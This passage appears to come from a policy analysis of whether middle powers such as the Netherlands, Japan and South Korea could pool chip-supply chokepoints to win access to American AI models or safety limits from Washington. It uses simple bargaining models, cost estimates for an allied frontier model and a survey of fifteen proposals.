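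Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, which would affect every version of the scheme, including one that China joined. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 760 H100s five months to train today could be trained in the same time with 95 of them three years from now. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the thresholds as models do better with less computing. But each reduction would bring more data centres under the rules, including university and company sites in countries far from the chip industry. There would still be only a few factories to monitor, but a growing number of governments would have to cooperate.

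## Could the dependent allies bargain together, and would they ask for safety?

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have negotiated with Washington separately, and none has gained much influence over American AI policy. After the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, some writers proposed that middle powers combine their chokepoints and bargain as a group. They mostly want the group to secure access to American models. Very few people want it to demand limits on how anyone builds AI models.

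### The case for pooling chokepoints

Judith Dada outlined the idea in the *Economist* after the cut-off. Dada also helped Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues write *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe falls so far behind in AI that it ends up "economically and politically sidelined". guywj writes in *The Future's Not Set* that the group Dada outlined would combine Dutch lithography, South Korean high-bandwidth memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise.

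Some of these are threats and others are closer to offers. The Dutch and South Korean governments could stop shipments, but Norway would mainly offer a good place for data centres, and Britain can't easily order its researchers to stop working for American companies. The list also leaves out Taiwan, which would be a very reluctant member because it relies on American protection against China.

The blogger guywj accepts that ASML gave the Dutch little leverage, because the United States could escalate into trade, finance and defence. A group would have more ways to respond, and nobody has seriously tried to form one. The blogger's essay replies to Leicht (2026), who estimates in *The Moonshot* that an allied frontier model would cost about $500 billion. Trying to form a bargaining group would cost little by comparison, even if the group broke up. If it held together, its members could later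 use the same alliance to build the model.

### Three suppliers instead of one

In the earlier hypothetical example, a single supplier couldn't force a buyer to accept a safety rule, because the buyer could respond to an embargo by cutting off parts and software.

Now suppose there are three such suppliers, and the rule is worth 15 to each. One withholds its product, and all three share that supplier's losses.

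| | One supplier alone | Three suppliers together |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the buyer accepts the rule | 15 | 45 |
| Loss from an embargo if the buyer does nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Loss from an embargo if the buyer replies | 100 | 100 |

A supplier acting alone would lose 20 to gain 15, while the group would lose the same 20 to gain 45. The group therefore has good reason to go ahead as long as the buyer does nothing. If the buyer responds, the group loses 100, more than twice what it gains from the rule. The group would need seven members for the rule to be worth that loss, since 7 × 15 = 105.

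Three members could instead try to deter the reply, by announcing that the other two will also stop deliveries if the buyer retaliates. An AI chip needs all three products, so the first embargo already does much of the damage. Suppose the other two embargoes together would cost the buyer another 60. Let $q$ be the chance that a reply makes the first supplier give in at once. The reply costs the buyer 10 in any case. It saves 60 if it works and brings a further loss of 60 if it fails, so it is worthwhile only if

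$$60q > 10 + 60(1-q), \quad \text{that is, if } q > 58\%.$$

A 17% chance was enough against a single supplier. This is the best reason to think a group could withstand escalation that one country could not.

But the buyer may reasonably doubt that the other two members would keep their promise to join in. Each would lose 20 by stopping deliveries, and 100 if the buyer also retaliated against it.

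### Separate deals and distrust

The buyer can also try to break up the group. Suppose a member thinks there is a 90% chance that the buyer will accept the rule and a 10% chance of a complete break that costs the member 100. Staying in the group is then worth

$$0.9 \times 15 - 0.1 \times 100 = 3.5.$$

The buyer could offer this member a tariff cut worth 4 to leave. If the group can't continue without that member, the buyer gives up 4 to avoid a rule that would have made it lose 7. The member has more reason to accept if it expects the others to win the rule without it, because it would then get both the tariff cut and the rule.

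A group that could survive losing one member would be harder to break up. The buyer would have to pay two members 4 each, and the total of 8 is more than the rule costs. The exception is if the first member's departure frightened the second into settling for less.

Washington can offer allies many separate deals, such as exemptions from its equipment rules or lower chip tariffs. Leicht expects it would tempt a close ally such as Britain with data-centre investment and a broad exemption from export controls. He suggests that members of a bargaining group commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form that a country can't take back if it leaves.

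The possible members also have reasons to distrust one another. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and that South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Some analysts see dependence on ASML itself as a risk. ORF Middle East, a think tank, warns Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates that relying on a single controlled supply chain makes them vulnerable, and ORF America's *Beyond ASML* proposes that those four countries develop their own EUV machines. Japan and South Korea are therefore being advised both to form a coalition with the Netherlands and to replace ASML, its most valuable company.

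Pooling AI chokepoints doesn't protect a group against pressure in other areas. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Leicht said the United States could respond with unrelated tariffs or by cutting intelligence cooperation, and that no clever AI policy would solve this. South Korea and Japan also rely on American troops for their defense, which access to Dutch chipmaking machines wouldn't replace.

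### Trading for access, or building a model

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, would rather have allies trade with the United States than confront it. In what Leicht calls "compute for access", a government supports new data centres and signs a long-term agreement with American developers. In return, the developers guarantee the government access to their models and set terms of access for the country's companies.

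The agreements should guard against three dangers. A developer may raise its prices, so the country needs several suppliers. It may divert scarce computing power to other customers, which is less harmful if the country has its own data centres. It may also cut the country off completely, as happened in June. Leicht thinks no contract can rule that out, and recommends secure data centres for national security work and a weaker allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback.

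The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks Europe would give up too much for access. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she objects to the assumption that access justifies almost any sacrifice, including energy and planning concessions for American cloud companies. An earlier essay, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), argued that tying European industry to American AI companies would make it more dependent. Such a deal does give the allies something durable, because a foreign company can't remove a data centre from their soil, but the data centre is worth much less without the developer's models and updates.

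If trading fails, Leicht thinks the only real protection is for allies to build a frontier model together. His estimates for the main costs over four years are:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to keep public support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
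| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | **486–511** |

The plan requires about three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, more than 11 times as many as Nvidia has promised South Korea. In the June interview, Leicht expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would bring it to nearly $600 billion by now.

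Washington could stop the project by refusing to let Nvidia sell the chips. In response, the allies would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and thinks it has a better chance than earlier Dutch efforts. The United States would only have to keep allowing sales, and Nvidia would have a reason to lobby for those sales because it depends on the allies' products.

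Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to join the shield, but doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain reliably would. Of the six, that leaves only the Netherlands, as an EU member, so the group would have ASML's machines but no high-bandwidth memory. He also thinks governments probably won't pay for the project at all.

Dylan, whose research on ASML found little leverage, has since tried to make the strongest case for national models. *Against Comparative Advantage* compares the usual advice against them with the World Bank's doubts about South Korea's plans for a steel industry, which later succeeded. Unlike a steelmaker, though, a country building a national model needs a rival government's permission to buy the most important parts.

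### Less confrontational strategies

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House paper (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson et al., 2026), sets out four options. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with similar countries, or hedge by using several suppliers.

Specialising suits countries that already have a strong industry, because they can use it to bargain for long-term access to models. They also have to keep control of that industry, and the paper treats Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind as a major strategic loss. Aligning with a superpower is faster and cheaper. The United Arab Emirates did so from a strong position because it had capital and energy to offer. But Chatham House warns that an aligned country may have to adopt the superpower's standards even if it prefers others.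 An ally of the United States would then have little say over how much testing a model needs.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) opposes using chokepoints to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs, computing power and testing, while each keeps control of its own applications. Governments could support this by committing part of their purchasing budgets, which total about €2 trillion a year in the EU. Members would have access only while they kept contributing, which would discourage separate deals.

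Even this might annoy Washington. The draft American letter of August 2026, which warned countries against joining China's AI organisation, objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China. Brookings points out that the phrase could also cover a group of only American allies.

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, suggests that middle powers act as certifiers between the superpowers. Nobody fully understands how advanced models work, so the United States and China can't easily verify each other's claims about them. This makes audits and certificates more valuable, and a country that both sides trust could provide them. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. Singapore seems the most plausible for a dispute over frontier models, because South Korea hosts American troops and India has its own border conflict with China. Any certifier would need both superpowers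 to let it examine their models.

Britain has chosen cooperation on testing. In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other governments had become interested in the British institute's methods after it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Kendall added that the work should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States. Of the three partners, only Germany has a chokepoint in chipmaking, through ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf, and Kendall didn't suggest using it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help advance this kind of cooperation.

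### What each would ask for

Most other proposals also start from access to AI models. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) find chokepoints useful in almost every possible future, and most useful when the best models are far ahead of the alternatives and Washington restricts them. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz advises the EU to keep its access by making the United States depend on it. By contrast, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) concentrates on using AI well in government and business, where Leicht and Ball think middle powers could lead.

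Two organisations connect access more directly with safety. Forethought wants middle powers first to keep their access and bargaining power, and then to ensure that any American superintelligence would refuse to crush them. The Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, and to promote the EU's code of practice as a worldwide safety baseline.

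The table sorts 15 proposals by their first aim. The next paragraphs describe three of them: one from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), the draft agreement on superintelligence, and a similar plan for middle powers.

| First aim | Proposals | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to advanced AI** | Dada's pooled chokepoints; Leicht's access deals; Leicht's allied model; the four Chatham House options; Winter-Levy; Barczentewicz; ECFR; Forethought | 8 |
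| **A larger economic share** | Leicht and Ball; Brookings | 2 |
| **Influence between the superpowers** | Tran | 1 |
| **Safety** | Britain's testing plan; Centre for Future Generations; the draft agreement on superintelligence; the middle-power plan against superintelligence | 4 |

Four of the 15 put safety first, and only two of those would use control of hardware to get it. This isn't a representative sample, and several were written just after a sudden loss of access. But governments also prioritized access at the G7 summit in June, where they discussed becoming trusted partners. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* argues that the real danger is "not rogue machines" but a supplier that can cut its customers off. A separate Chatham House paper on AI governance (2026) says that middle powers are struggling to close a widening gap in capacity, and that serious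 coordination may have to wait for a crisis.

### Using chokepoints to obtain safety limits

ECFR's *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* proposes the most moderate terms. It would first use lithography exports to obtain computing power and models. It also suggests giving foreigners access to European data or manufacturing only if they sign the EU's code of practice. With enough leverage, Europe might persuade the United States and China to accept a minimum level of regulation at the global AI summits. ECFR doesn't specify the minimum, and it acknowledges that EU countries may not agree to use lithography as leverage because the Netherlands would bear the cost.

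The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. Members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. They might lift the limits on AI development only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and had agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. But the United States and China would lead the agreement, so it isn't a way for dependent allies to bargain with Washington.

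The plan for middle powers would at first operate without the superpowers. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services, until other countries joined a system for verifying that nobody was building superintelligence. Those who proposed it concede that the United States could press members one at a time, and have suggested very heavy penalties for leaving.

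The demand is enormous, and Washington might refuse it even if that meant a complete embargo. In one respect, though, the threat is more believable than one made to win access. An embargo would leave American developers with fewer chips to train and run models, which would deprive a group seeking access of what it wanted but give a group seeking slower AI development part of its goal. The threat has this advantage only if the group's governments really believe that superintelligence would be a disaster, and none of the six has adopted that as policy.

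### Would more access make AI safer?

A government can't write good rules for models its experts have never examined. If a coalition won Dutch, Japanese and South Korean testers the kind of access the British institute has, more countries could judge whether a proposed standard would work.

The access deals mostly concern the right to use finished models. That helps a hospital or a bank, but safety testing requires access before launch and details of the safeguards. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, got Mythos 5 too late to influence its release. Allies that want an access deal to improve safety would have to write pre-release testing into it.

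Access can also make governments less willing to ask for limits. A country that has negotiated early use of every new model benefits from quick releases, so it may hesitate to support a rule that delays them, particularly if it fears losing its early access. Britain's refusal to require independent testing suggests that this is a real danger.

An allied frontier model might make the race worse. The United States and China currently have one relationship to settle before they can agree to slow down, and a third frontier power would increase that to three relationships. Leicht considers the project worthless unless it reaches the frontier, so it would have to match American speed. But he argues that it would face less commercial pressure than American developers because governments would pay for it. The allies would also be able to offer restraint of their own in exchange for American restraint,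 which they can't do now.

A cheaper model that stayed a few months behind the leaders would create a different problem. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Leicht warns that if allies openly released such a model four months after each American advance, everyone, including terrorists, would have the same dangerous capabilities, and American defenders would have only four months to prepare.

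The request most likely to improve both access and safety goes further than a time limit on American reviews. The allies would ask that American reviewers and allied institutes examine a model at the same time, and that approved users in every participating country receive it on the same day. The allies would no longer wait behind American customers, and testers would have time to report a fault. If testing took ten days, the burden on the United States would be small enough that even a weak coalition would have some chance of success.
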